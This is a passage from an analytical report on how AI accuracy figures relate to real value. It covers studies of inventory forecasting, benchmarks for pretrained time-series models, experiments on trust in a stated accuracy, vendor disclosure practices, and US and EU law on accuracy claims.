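The result differed when Chin and colleagues repeated their test on 250 products from the M5 competition, a contest to predict Walmart's sales. The full M5 dataset has 42,840 series (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2022, *M5 accuracy competition*). More accurate methods generally gave better service on the 250 products, with a correlation of +0.359 between accuracy and the simpler measure of service. The correlation was −0.582 for the logistics company's parts and −0.173 for spare parts from Britain's Royal Air Force. Only about 5% of monthly sales figures in the M5 test period were zero, so a method had little room to improve its score by forecasting zero.

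Chin and colleagues report that an earlier study of the M5 data, *Forecast accuracy and inventory performance* (Theodorou, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2025), also found a weak positive link. According to the study's summary, the strength of the link may depend on the products, the stocking policy and the costs.

Marik and colleagues also used M5 data, but forecast sales of individual products a day ahead, with shortages costing five times as much as leftovers. Of their seven methods, a type of neural network called a temporal CNN led to the lowest stock costs, 18.7% below those of the naive rule.

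| Method | Average absolute error | Cost per day | Share of demand met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive rule | 1.505 | 4.521 | 53.4% |
| Gradient boosting | 1.293 | 3.854 | 60.5% |
| LSTM (another neural network) | 1.243 | 3.704 | 62.0% |
| Temporal CNN | 1.293 | 3.674 | 63.2% |

More accurate forecasts generally led to lower stock costs, but the temporal CNN's forecasts led to lower costs than the LSTM's despite larger errors. The costs and errors in the table imply that the temporal CNN's forecasts were about 0.10 units a day too high on average, while the LSTM's were only about 0.01 too high. When shortages cost only twice as much as leftovers, the LSTM's forecasts led to lower costs.

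Average sales were about 1.6 units a day, so even the temporal CNN would be about 20% accurate by WMAPE. A buyer would probably reject a product described as "20% accurate", even though it saves money.

The study probably understates what the shop could save, because its simulated shop ordered the forecast amount instead of the 83rd percentile of demand that the newsvendor rule gives. This left more than a third of demand unmet, even with the best forecasting method.

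In *Bridging Forecast Accuracy and Inventory KPIs*, Fukuhara, Alabdallah and colleagues (2026) simulated truck breakdowns at four dealers over three years and used seven methods to forecast demand for replacement parts. Croston's method led to the lowest total costs, about 10% below those of XGBoost, a popular machine-learning method, although its average error was 21% larger. A random forest had the same average error as XGBoost, but its total costs were almost as low as those of Croston's method. Within individual scenarios, the correlation between error and cost averaged close to zero.

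These results are stronger evidence that accuracy fails to predict cost than that accurate forecasts are harmful. The demand was artificial, every part had the same price and delivery time, and the researchers tuned their models to minimise average absolute error, which encourages low forecasts for parts with many periods of zero demand.

These studies conflict less than their headlines suggest. If shortages and leftovers both cost $1 a unit, and a shop orders exactly what the forecast says, its cost in dollars equals the total absolute error in units, so the forecast with the lowest absolute error is the cheapest. When the two costs differ, accuracy is still a reasonable guide for products that sell regularly, because their median sales are close to their average sales and minimising absolute error is less likely to push forecasts towards zero. Accuracy is least reliable as a guide when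 products have many periods without sales, shortages are expensive, and the company uses one stocking rule for every forecast.

A company can avoid the problem by using pinball loss to score forecasts of the percentile it plans to order. For the 83rd percentile, this measure adds 5/6 for each unit short and 1/6 for each unit left over. Multiplying by 6 gives $5 and $1, the shop's costs, so the method with the lowest pinball loss is also the cheapest for a single order. Where orders contain several parts or take months to arrive, a replay of past orders like the one by Chin and colleagues is a better test. Developers can also build cost into the forecast. *Multi-objective probabilistic forecast combination for inventory demand* (2026) combines several forecasts to optimise both accuracy and cost. On Walmart and Royal Air Force data, it reports better results on both than single models or a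 simple average achieved.

### How developers benchmark pretrained forecasting models

Until recently, a company had to fit a forecasting model to its own sales. It can now use a time-series foundation model, which is pretrained on a huge collection of past series and can forecast a new one straight away. Google released TimesFM-3, which was trained on more than a trillion data points, on 31 August 2026. According to *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025), these models extend to new series but, unlike language models, not to new kinds of task.

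Developers compare forecasting models on public benchmarks. GIFT-Eval has 97 tasks from 55 datasets, and *fev-bench* (2025) has 100 tasks from 96 datasets. In 46 of the fev-bench tasks, models can also use related information, such as prices and promotions, which GIFT-Eval leaves out. This matters to retailers because a promotion can change demand more than anything in the sales history.

Pretrained models do well on these tests. The 2026 review *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* found that three of them beat every statistical and neural baseline listed in a set of GIFT-Eval results, which were scored with a version of pinball loss averaged over several percentiles. Google reports that TimesFM-3 ranks first among pretrained models on three benchmarks.

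Leakage is again a concern, because benchmark scores may be too high if a model was trained on the test data. Ebrahim and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that only about 6% of 401 evaluation datasets were absent from the training data of all 22 models examined. An overlap of 0.1% could change MAPE by 8 to 29 percentage points. TimesFM-3's documented real-world training data excludes GIFT-Eval's test datasets, but its developers also used artificial series that they have not fully described.

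To avoid the problem, Ebrahim and colleagues generated 7,200 new series from nine known processes. In forecasts over 12 periods, TimesFM-3's error was never more than 1.31 times that of the best method for a given process and length of history. Every standard statistical method had at least 2.2 times the best method's error in at least one case. But ARIMA, a classical method, was 21–24% more accurate than TimesFM-3 on one type of strongly seasonal data with at least four years of monthly history. TimesFM-3 was also unreliable over long horizons. For a product whose sales had levelled off near 200 units, it forecast a fall to 128 by the 48th month.

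### Do the scores carry over to sparse demand?

Benchmarks contain few products that rarely sell. Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *When, Not How Much*, calculated that only 24% of forecast periods in the GIFT-Eval benchmark and 1.6% in BOOM contain at least 40% zeros. They tested 12 pretrained models on five sparse datasets, including the M5 data and sales from another retailer. Each model had to rank 64 future days or hours by how likely they were to see any activity, such as a sale.

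On a scale where 0 is a random order and 1 is perfect, the best model beat a simple reference, such as the usual pattern for each day of the week, by at most 0.031. On a measure based on AUC, the median model did worse than the simple reference on all five datasets.

Seven of the 12 models give the median as their forecast, and the median is zero whenever the chance of a sale is below 50%. A day with a 1% chance and a day with a 49% chance both get a forecast of zero. Some of the missing information is still inside the models. A small classifier trained on the internal data of six of them, using past sales as examples, ranked days better than the model's own forecast in 29 of 30 comparisons. The gains on the M5 data were small, so much of the timing of sales may be unpredictable from past sales.

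Ebrahim and colleagues got a similar result with the simulated spare part. TimesFM-3's median forecast had a good MASE of 0.68 to 0.78, but only because the forecast was close to zero, and its bias was nearly as bad as that of forecasting no sales at all. TimesFM-3 also returns nine percentiles for each period, from the 10th to the 90th, and averaging these nearly removed the bias. Its percentiles had a pinball loss of 0.288 to 0.325, slightly worse than the 0.282 to 0.314 from using the percentiles of the part's past sales. Demand in the simulation didn't depend on earlier demand, which favours that simple method. The pretrained model might do better on a real part whose orders come in waves.

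A buyer with sparse demand should ask how a pretrained model compares with the percentiles of past sales, and whether its ranges contain the stated share of outcomes for similar products. TimesFM-3's 80% ranges contained 81% of outcomes on average across the simulated series, but the share varied from 58% to 92% across combinations of simulated process and history length. The highest percentile it provides is the 90th, so it can't directly set the stock of a part whose shortages cost 19 times as much as leftovers, which needs the 95th. The licence for its weights allows only non-commercial use, so a retailer couldn't run the released model for its own orders.

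## How buyers read accuracy claims and what sellers tell them

Most buyers see only a headline accuracy figure, not a table like Model A's. Some researchers have tested how people respond to such figures, and others have recorded what providers disclose when buyers ask for more.

### How people respond to a stated accuracy

Lai and Tan (2019), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. About 80 people took part in each version of the experiment, and each judged 20 reviews. Half of the reviews were fake, and without help people were right 51.1% of the time, about as often as a coin toss. They were right 61.9% of the time when they also saw a model's prediction, and 74.6% when the screen also correctly stated that the model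 was about 87% accurate.

Lai and Tan then kept the model's predictions the same and changed the stated accuracy to 70%, 60% or 50%. People followed the model slightly less often as the figure fell. But even those who saw "50%" followed it more often than people who saw no figure, although a model that is right half the time on this task is useless. When Lai and Tan added an explanation that 50% meant "correct 5 out of 10 times", people followed the model about 10% less often, and the difference between them and people who saw no figure was no longer statistically significant.

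Any extra detail may have a similar effect. When Lai and Tan highlighted random words in each review, as if they explained the model's verdict, people also followed the model more often. That trust did no harm here because the model really was 87% accurate.

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) reports larger experiments in which crowd workers predicted whether people at real speed-dating events wanted to see their dates again. Each worker made a prediction, saw the model's prediction, and could then change their own. In the first experiment, 1,994 workers saw the same model predictions, but some saw no accuracy figure and others saw a figure of 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%.

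Workers who saw an accuracy figure of 90% or 95% followed the model more often than other workers. Those who saw 60% or 70% behaved much like those who saw no figure, which conflicts with Lai and Tan's result. The wording may explain the difference, because Yin and colleagues told workers that the figure was the share of past daters the model had predicted correctly. That is close to the "5 out of 10" explanation that removed the effect in Lai and Tan's study.

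The stated accuracy had a modest effect, explaining 6.1% of the variation in how often workers switched to the model's answer after disagreeing with it. Most of the remaining variation came from differences between workers.

### After people see the model's results

Workers learned halfway through the speed-dating task, after 20 predictions, how many the model had got right. Yin and colleagues varied this observed accuracy across their three experiments.

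| Experiment | Workers | Stated accuracy | Observed accuracy | Effect of the stated figure afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,994 | None, 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% | 80% | Smaller, but still there |
| 2 | 757 | 60% or 90% | 55% | None detected |
| 2 | (same workers, split) | 60% or 90% | 100% | Still there |
| 3 | 1,042 | 50% or 90% | 55%, 80% or 100% | Still there in all three cases |

In the first experiment, the stated accuracy explained 6.1% of the variation in switching before workers had experience with the model and 1.4% afterward. Experience therefore reduced the claim's influence but did not eliminate it. In the third experiment, workers who had seen the model get only 11 of 20 predictions right still followed it more if its stated accuracy was 90% than if it was 50%.

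It's unclear how much weight the 20 results deserved. If a model gets 16 of 20 right, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. The stated figures came from tests on 500 people, so they were better evidence, as long as the new cases resembled the test cases. *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) describes heavy reliance on a few observed results as potentially irrational. But when the deployer's cases differ from the test data, a few local results may be better evidence than a large test.

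Rechkemmer and Yin repeated the speed-dating task and also showed people the model's confidence in each prediction. Confidence affected how likely people thought a prediction was to be right, but had no reliable effect on whether they followed it. The model's stated accuracy and the accuracy people observed affected both. Staff may therefore give more weight to a model's overall accuracy than to its confidence score for a particular customer, although the confidence score is more useful if it is calibrated.

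### Newer studies

A person can follow a model more often without making better decisions. In *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making*, Chae, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 179 students, researchers and paid online participants to judge loan applications with a model's advice. The researchers told one group that the model was 96% accurate and the other that it was 63% accurate, though both used the same model, which was 85% accurate. Each person judged four cases, including two deliberately chosen because the model got them wrong.

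The 96% group made an average of 2.05 correct decisions out of four, and the 63% group made 2.30. Chae and colleagues suggest that the high figure made people trust the model too much. But both groups agreed with the model equally often, in about 3.3 cases out of four. The averages imply that the 63% group followed correct advice 90% of the time and wrong advice 75% of the time, while the 96% group followed correct advice 83% of the time and wrong advice 81% of the time. If the effect is real, the high figure made people worse at telling correct advice from wrong advice.

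The evidence for it is fragile, though. Most of the gap comes from one of the three subgroups in the 96% group, even though all three had seen the same things up to that point. Without that subgroup, the gap shrinks from 0.26 decisions to about 0.10.

People can also underuse a good model. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered 37.0% of difficult questions correctly on their own and 49.8% after seeing an AI system's answers. They knew the system had been right about 76% of the time in the past. If it did as well on these questions, they would have scored much higher by copying every answer. Explanations made participants more confident but no more accurate. The study's test statistics imply only about 27 participants.

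In both this study and Lai and Tan's, people who had the model's answers were less accurate than the figure they were shown. A provider's figure normally describes the model alone, but a deployer's results depend on both the model and the staff who use it. If the retention team skips flagged customers it finds implausible, the company can get at most Model A's 50% recall from the list.

In *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) found that familiar analogies helped people understand a stated accuracy but didn't necessarily help them use the system better. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) reports that people made better decisions when the researchers adjusted a calibrated model's probabilities using prospect theory, a theory of how people weigh risks.

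### From crowd workers to managers

A crowd worker decides whether to accept one prediction at a time, whereas a manager usually decides once whether to buy a system, with colleagues to consult and far more to lose. Yin and colleagues offered some workers 10 cents for each correct answer and found no effect on trust, but they warn that larger stakes might matter. *Misplaced Trust* (2020) examined how people with different levels of skill in maths, logic and machine learning respond to a model's recommendations. Rechkemmer and Yin cite it as evidence that these skills may also affect how well people match their trust to a model's confidence.

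Professional training is not a reliable safeguard, however. Lai and Tan cite earlier research in which even doctors struggled to interpret numbers and act on them. Managers, like crowd workers, will probably find a claim of 95% accuracy more persuasive than one of 70% and rarely ask what the figure leaves out, though the sizes of the effects will probably differ.

Managers are also likely to learn less from experience. The workers in the speed-dating study learned the model's results within minutes, but the subscription company has to wait a quarter. Rare outcomes make the feedback even less useful. If the company tries out Model A on 20 customers, on average one will leave, and in about a third of such trials nobody will. The manager would probably see about 19 correct predictions out of 20 and conclude that the provider's 94% accuracy claim was fair, without learning whether the model can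 identify customers who will leave.

A demonstration can also mislead because the provider's choice of cases can make a product seem better or worse without changing its accuracy. Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, showed 225 people the output of invented classifiers that sorted sentences about shopping for a laptop or a jacket. Three of the classifiers were 73% accurate, but one made its mistakes on easy sentences, one on difficult sentences, and one on sentences that nobody could have sorted, such as "I am going to buy a new cheap one". People judged the classifier that failed on the unsortable sentences to be the most accurate of the three and the one that failed on easy sentences the least.

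People may have good reasons to care about the mistakes they notice. Papenmeier and colleagues describe an earlier study of a tool that found meeting requests in emails. Users thought the tool was less accurate when its makers set it to avoid false alarms than when they set it to avoid missed meetings. These users were considering how much trouble each kind of error caused them.

### What providers write on the form

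The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 American public bodies, mostly state and local governments, asks providers to complete an AI FactSheet. Its 23 open questions include how the provider measures performance and what the current results are. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) analysed the 39 FactSheets completed by October 2025 and interviewed nine people from providers and ten from public agencies.

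Of the 39 FactSheets, 21 contained no performance results. In 18 of those, the provider mentioned a measure, such as accuracy or word error rate, without giving a number. Most of the FactSheets with results gave an overall score from tests on data that the provider described only as "internal" or "proprietary". None of the results came from a public dataset.

One provider reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". A buyer can't tell from this claim how many responses the provider tested, who wrote the questions, who judged the answers, or how well a simpler system would have done.

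Some providers answered the question about performance with business results, such as a 70% to 90% cut in the time staff spend writing reports. These results are closer to what a buyer wants to know than accuracy is. But they need the same supporting details as an accuracy claim, including which staff and reports they cover, and a cut in writing time doesn't measure how many mistakes the reports contained.

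Two reviewers also scored each FactSheet from 1 to 3 on several topics, using a scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a Washington think tank. Twenty-two FactSheets got the lowest score for evaluation, and the same number did for describing training data. The FactSheets did best on explaining what the products were for, with 16 getting the top score.

The sample is small and not representative. Providers on the list had chosen to deal with a group that promotes disclosure, so other providers may disclose even less. But the coalition publishes many of the forms, and providers might tell a buyer more in private. Many of the products were chatbots and writing tools, whose accuracy is harder to define than a churn model's.

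### Why providers say so little

The providers interviewed gave several reasons for not disclosing more. American public-records laws let anyone request documents that a company sends to a government agency, and one provider worried that its answers "could get right into your competitor's hands". Another didn't want to describe its methods because "that's our edge". Small companies without legal departments were particularly cautious. Some providers built on models from larger companies, so they couldn't describe the training data.

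Many providers also treated the form as advertising. The coalition's public, searchable list of FactSheets works as a catalogue, and one provider wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its entry. Some buyers encouraged this. A finance specialist for one city reported caring only about how a product solved the problem, not how it was programmed.

These reasons explain the missing details about methods and training data better than they explain the missing results. A provider that reports 50% recall and 42% precision reveals almost nothing about how its model works, but it gives competitors a number to beat and customers a reason to hesitate. Other providers may never have run a proper test. Kuehnert and colleagues chose not to guess at motives from the forms, and it's impossible to tell from the forms alone whether a provider is hiding a bad result or has no result.

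### When a buyer asks directly

For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2025), Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed 19 employees of seven American cities between December 2023 and June 2024. Several said providers refused to give basic information, often claiming it was intellectual property. Some providers wouldn't break down their accuracy figures by demographic group. One told an IT director that basic information about its model's performance was "proprietary". Her city required an AI review before any purchase, so she turned the product down. In other cities, reviewers couldn't block purchases, and many purchases went ahead even though the provider had not met the city's standards.

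Getting an accuracy figure didn't always help. A privacy manager said her department asked providers for R-squared, the share of the variation in outcomes that a model accounts for, but had nobody who could tell whether the value was good. Providers also tested their products on their own private datasets, so cities couldn't compare results across products.

One team bought a chatbot without discussing the risk of wrong answers with the provider. Another city bought a gunshot detection system and found that the provider would not share evaluations or explain how to carry one out, so its staff had to devise their own measures.

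The buying process made checking harder. Cities had to sign a contract and pay before they could test products that providers kept behind a paywall. Many purchases also bypassed competitive bidding, either because they were cheap enough for an employee to make with a purchasing card or because the city joined another government's contract. In those cases, the city may not ask for performance results.

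Some providers were evasive, but the maker of an autonomous drone told one city about its product's limitations, and the city changed its rules to keep the drone out of places where it would be inaccurate.

### Private firms

Most of this evidence comes from public buyers, partly because their rules and documents are easier to study. The best evidence here on private firms is indirect. In *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people about benchmarks, the standard tests whose scores developers publish. Eight of them, including engineers, a chief technology officer and a venture capitalist, worked on products.

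The interviewees mainly used benchmarks to compare models. A low score could rule a model out, but a high score was rarely enough to decide in its favor. A software developer had never seen a company decide whether to launch a product based on a benchmark. A research scientist got "very nervous" when colleagues cited a score as evidence that a model was ready. The chief technology officer said that no benchmark covered his customers' kind of data, so the company relied on manual checks instead of automated tests.

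People who worked on speech recognition were an exception. They trusted their benchmarks because word error rate, the share of words a system gets wrong, measures almost exactly what a user wants from a transcript.

These are the habits of technical people judging general-purpose models, and Hardy and colleagues sought interviewees with relevant expertise. A retention manager choosing churn software may have neither the skill nor the staff to do the same. Schwartz and Waters (2026) argue in *Real-World AI Evaluation* that organisations' leaders generally lack dependable evidence about how AI performs in their own workplaces. They note that a figure such as an 11% error rate rarely comes with an explanation of what it is 11% of. They have an interest in this argument because their paper promotes a testing programme they are setting up, but the interviews with city staff support their argument.

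When selling to private companies rather than cities, providers needn't worry about public-records requests and can share results under a confidentiality agreement. A large company can also insist on a trial with its own data. But private companies usually have no duty to compare bids systematically. According to a history of computer benchmarks cited by Hardy and colleagues, governments had to compare suppliers fairly and thoroughly, while private companies might prefer something cheaper and less rigorous.

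### Why honest figures go unrewarded

Economists call the basic problem information asymmetry, meaning that one side of a deal knows more than the other. Suppose three providers offer the subscription company Models A, B and C, and none of them lies. If the company chooses by accuracy, it will buy Model C, although Model B would earn it nearly three times as much.

Model B's provider could offer to test its model properly on the company's records, but that costs money, and a buyer who can't judge the test can't tell a careful result from a careless one. A competitor can skip the work, quote a better figure and charge the same price. Providers who want to test carefully then have a reason to stop, because the extra expense wins no sales.

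In theory, buyers could fix this by treating silence as bad news, but only if they can compare the published figures and are free to walk away. Providers with the best results would publish them to stand out. The remaining providers would then look worse, so the next best would publish too, until only the worst stayed silent. The IT director who refused the "proprietary" answer was treating silence this way, but many of the cities could neither compare figures nor walk away.

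Buyers also need to notice when a provider states no accuracy figure. In the first speed-dating experiment, people treated a model with no stated accuracy much like one with 60% or 70%. If managers do the same, a provider whose model is 70% accurate gains nothing by publishing that figure, while one whose model is 95% accurate gains a lot. Buyers would then see mostly high figures, even if every published figure were true. The FactSheets are consistent with this, but the providers' other reasons for saying little could also explain them.

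Providers also have incentives to be open about accuracy. Most of the providers whom Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed supported stricter evaluation, often because it would help them stand out and avoid customers whom their products didn't suit. One said that sharing more had led to better opportunities with state and local governments. Openness is most likely to help providers that depend on repeat business and whose buyers eventually see the results. The buyer of a churn model, for example, can see them within a quarter if it withholds offers from a random group of flagged customers. Providers may also face legal penalties for claims they can't support.

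## What the law requires of an accuracy claim

In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices, accused Workado of advertising its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate when it couldn't support that figure. Workado sold the tool mainly to marketers, students and other writers. The company settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and the FTC made its order final that August.

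### Where Workado's 98% came from

According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado's tool used a free model that students in Norway had made for an undergraduate thesis on detecting machine-written academic text. The students had trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and had posted their test results online.

Workado took its 98.3% accuracy figure from the students' test on academic text. It advertised that the tool was trained on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays, and that it also worked on text from Claude, Bard and GPT-4. Workado never tested the tool on the kind of marketing copy its customers submitted.

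The students had also tested the model on non-academic text, where their best accuracy was 74.5% and the model caught only 53.2% of the AI-written texts. When the FTC announced the case, it described the 53% as the accuracy rate on general-purpose content, and the head of its consumer protection bureau said the product "did no better than a coin toss".

But 53.2% is the model's recall, the share of AI-written texts it caught, not its accuracy. If both figures come from the same test, and half the texts in it were AI-written, the model correctly cleared about 96% of the human texts, while a coin toss would have cleared half. About 93% of its flags were right. The coin-toss comparison is fair for the customer the complaint describes, a marketer who writes with AI and wants to know whether a detector would notice, but too harsh for an editor who checks articles by freelancers.

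None of this rescues the advertisement. Even 74.5% is far below 98%, and Workado had the lower figure in front of it.

### What counts as evidence

Under the FTC's *Decision and Order*, Workado may make claims about how well its detection products work only if they are not misleading and the company has "competent and reliable evidence" for them. Workado must have that evidence when it first makes a claim and each time it repeats the claim. The order defines such evidence as tests, studies or other evidence that qualified people have produced and evaluated objectively, using methods that their profession generally accepts as accurate and reliable.

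The definition sets no minimum sample size and names no metric. The list of records that Workado must keep is more informative. It includes documents on:

- why the testers chose their methods and metrics
- where the test data came from, and what share of cases belonged to each class
- what they did to keep training data out of the test
- why the test data suit the product's expected uses
- any statistical analysis, including confusion matrices.

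Together, these records would answer most of the questions that a bare "94% accurate" leaves open, but Workado has to keep them only for the FTC and doesn't have to show them to customers. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) described a duty to post a statement of the evidence online within a day of making a claim. Neither the *Decision and Order* (2025) that the FTC proposed in April nor the final version contains this duty, although a definition in both refers to a provision on public statements. The reference may be a drafting error or left over from a term that the two sides dropped.

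Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to require independent testing, and one also wanted Workado to publish its tool's performance. The FTC declined, saying the existing terms were adequate.

The order imposes no fine. Workado must email its subscribers about the settlement and file compliance reports, and each future violation could cost it up to $53,088. The order lasts for at least 20 years but covers only products that detect AI-made content. It wouldn't apply to Workado's accuracy claims if the company began selling software that predicts customer churn, though the general ban on deception would.

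The law firm Crowell & Moring advised clients in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) that the evidence standard for AI performance claims was still developing.

### Would "94% accurate" be legal?

Under the FTC's rule, a company can break the law by making a claim without adequate support, even if the claim later turns out to be true. The FTC therefore doesn't have to establish a product's real accuracy before it acts.

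Model A's provider would satisfy this part of the rule if it had tested the model properly on the company's 100,000 subscribers. The FTC would then have to argue that the claim misleads even though the figure is true and well supported, because of what a reasonable buyer would take it to mean. That argument looks strong against "spots 94% of customers who are about to leave", since the model finds only half of them. It is weaker against "94% accurate", and weaker still if the brochure defines accuracy in a footnote. Workado's case doesn't settle the question, because Workado lacked adequate evidence for its figure.

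### Other American cases

The FTC brought similar cases before the one against Workado. In December 2024 it accused IntelliVision, which sells facial recognition software, of lacking evidence for its claims that the software had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market and was free of gender or racial bias. A week earlier it had settled with Evolv, which sells AI-assisted security scanners to schools, over claims that the scanners could detect weapons while ignoring harmless items. Some schools won the right to cancel their contracts, a remedy that Workado's subscribers didn't get.

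The cases continued after the administration changed. The commissioners, all Republicans by then, approved the Workado order unanimously. In December 2025 the FTC set aside an earlier AI order, against the writing tool Rytr, but that case was about customers' ability to generate fake reviews, not an accuracy claim.

A state case comes closest to the problem of undefined metrics. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises patients' records for hospital staff. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, which the attorney general alleged was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing, but the settlement requires it to explain what any such metric means and how it is calculated, or have an independent auditor check the claim. This goes further than the Workado order in the way that matters most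 to buyers, because an unaudited number has to come with an explanation.

These cases involved schools and hospitals as well as consumers, so a regulator can act on sales to organisations. A business that bought a disappointing churn model still can't sue under the FTC Act, which only the government can enforce, so it would have to rely on state law or its contract. A competitor can sue over false advertising under another federal law, the Lanham Act. Model B's provider might have a case if Model C's provider invented its 95.5% figure, but not if the figure is true and merely irrelevant to profit.

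### Accuracy duties in the EU AI Act

American regulators mostly act after a company has made a claim, but the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to measure and report accuracy before selling them. *Article 15*, on the European Commission's website, requires these systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout their life. Providers must declare the level of accuracy and the metrics they used in the instructions for use.

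Article 13 adds that the instructions must cover the accuracy a deployer can expect, the foreseeable circumstances that could change it and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups of people. Annex IV requires the provider's technical file to justify the choice of metrics, describe the test data, include signed and dated test reports, and state the accuracy for the people or groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used.

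Only regulators can demand the technical file, though, and a deployer has no general right to see it. Suppose a credit-scoring provider declares 97% accuracy for a population in which 3% of borrowers default. The lender sees the 97% in the instructions, but any justification for using accuracy as the metric is in the technical file.

The European Commission's *Recital 74* page urges providers to give deployers performance information "free of misunderstandings or misleading statements". This is the closest the Act comes to addressing figures that are true but misleading. Recitals explain a law's purpose and can guide how courts read it, but they create no duties of their own.

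### Which systems, and from when

The accuracy duty covers only high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. The first is the uses listed in Annex III, which include employment, education and credit assessment, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The list covers tools that rank job applicants, score a person's creditworthiness, or price life and health insurance for individuals. The second group is AI in products that already need outside safety checks, such as many medical devices. It probably includes DERM, the skin-cancer app.

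Annex III does not list ordinary churn prediction or demand forecasting, and its credit entry excludes systems for detecting financial fraud. A churn model does profile individuals, but profiling alone doesn't make a system high-risk if its use is not listed. However, if a company trained the same kind of model on its own staff to predict who would quit, and used the scores in promotion decisions, the system would probably be high-risk.

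The EU AI Act's accuracy requirement does not yet apply, even to the systems it covers. It was due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed that date to 2 December 2027 and set 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, citing late technical standards, among other delays.

The duties will apply to systems already on the market by those dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private employer could therefore still be using a hiring tool in 2031 whose provider never had to declare its accuracy under the Act. How many systems stay exempt will depend largely on whether authorities treat routine retraining as a significant change.

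For churn and forecasting software, European buyers have to rely on older law. The EU's directive on misleading advertising protects businesses (a separate directive protects consumers) and lets courts require advertisers to produce evidence for their factual claims. Like the American rule, it works better against unsupported figures than uninformative ones.

### Four choices the Act leaves to providers

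The Act doesn't say how much accuracy is appropriate. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues identify four choices a provider has to make before it can answer that question, and argue that each involves a judgment about acceptable harm as well as a technical decision. Their example is melanoma detection, but the choices are also easy to see in credit scoring.

Choosing metrics means deciding which mistakes matter. A lender loses money on each borrower who defaults and a little interest on each good applicant it wrongly rejects, but the rejected applicant may lose a house. Net benefit calculated from the lender's costs leaves out the applicant's harm, although the purpose of the Act is to protect people from such harm. A provider could give wrongful rejections a larger weight, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that this requires assuming the two harms can be compared on one scale, which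 is contested when one is a death and the other is a clinic's wasted time.

The provider must then decide how to balance the metrics. A single combined score is easier to check against a limit, but it doesn't show the trade-off between them. Annex IV requires separate accuracy figures for groups of people but doesn't explicitly require them for metrics such as recall and precision. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues think the same reasoning should apply to groups and metrics.

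To measure the metrics, developers have to choose test data that represent the people the system will judge, and estimate the uncertainty in the results. They usually try to keep the same mix of characteristics in the test set as in the whole dataset, which becomes difficult when they have to match sex, ethnicity, age and outcome at once. A test set can match the dataset on each characteristic and still contain too few people with a particular combination. In a test on 10,000 borrowers with a 3% default rate, a group that makes up 2% of borrowers would contain about six defaulters, so a recall figure for that group would be almost meaningless.

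Last, the provider must choose the minimum acceptable performance. It might compare the system with the people it replaces, but it still has to decide whether to use an average loan officer or the best one. The minimum also depends on the system's role. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest that a melanoma tool replacing dermatologists' check-ups should outperform dermatologists, while a lower standard may be enough for one that supplements visits to a general practitioner.

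I find their case for flexibility convincing up to a point.

No single required accuracy percentage would make sense for both a hiring tool and a heart monitor. But in most cases providers assess their own compliance, so the company that gains most from a low standard also sets it. An authority might not examine the decision until something has gone wrong.

### The unfinished standard

Technical standards are supposed to fill some of this gap. Providers don't have to follow them, but if a provider follows a standard that the EU has formally recognised, authorities presume that the provider meets the legal duty the standard covers.

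The European standard for accuracy, prEN 18229-2, is still a draft. Serbia's standards institute, ISS, plans to adopt the identical text. Its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025) lists a comment period ending on 6 January 2026 and the next stage on 5 May 2026. CEN and CENELEC (2025), the European bodies responsible, decided to speed up their AI standards by skipping the final formal vote when the public consultation on a draft goes well. They would then deal with any comments in the next version, so providers may have to work with a first edition that has known faults.

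The first AI Act standard to gain formal recognition covers quality management, not accuracy. The Commission announced it on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). The following month, the European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog for maladministration, asked the Commission to be more open about how these standards are written (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

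Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the accuracy standard to describe procedures, such as how to select and validate metrics, and to leave the hard judgments to providers. The standard therefore probably won't specify what recall a lender's credit model needs.

### When a figure becomes a promise

For most churn and forecasting software, the contract matters more than any regulator. A warranty is a promise in a contract that something is true, and the buyer can claim compensation if it isn't. Sales talk, which American lawyers call puffery, is praise too vague to rely on, so it isn't a warranty. "Industry-leading accuracy" is almost certainly sales talk, while "The system correctly predicted 94% of outcomes in a test on 100,000 subscribers" is a statement of fact. "95% accurate" falls in between because it gives a number but doesn't describe a test, and a court would look at what the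 buyer could reasonably have understood it to mean.

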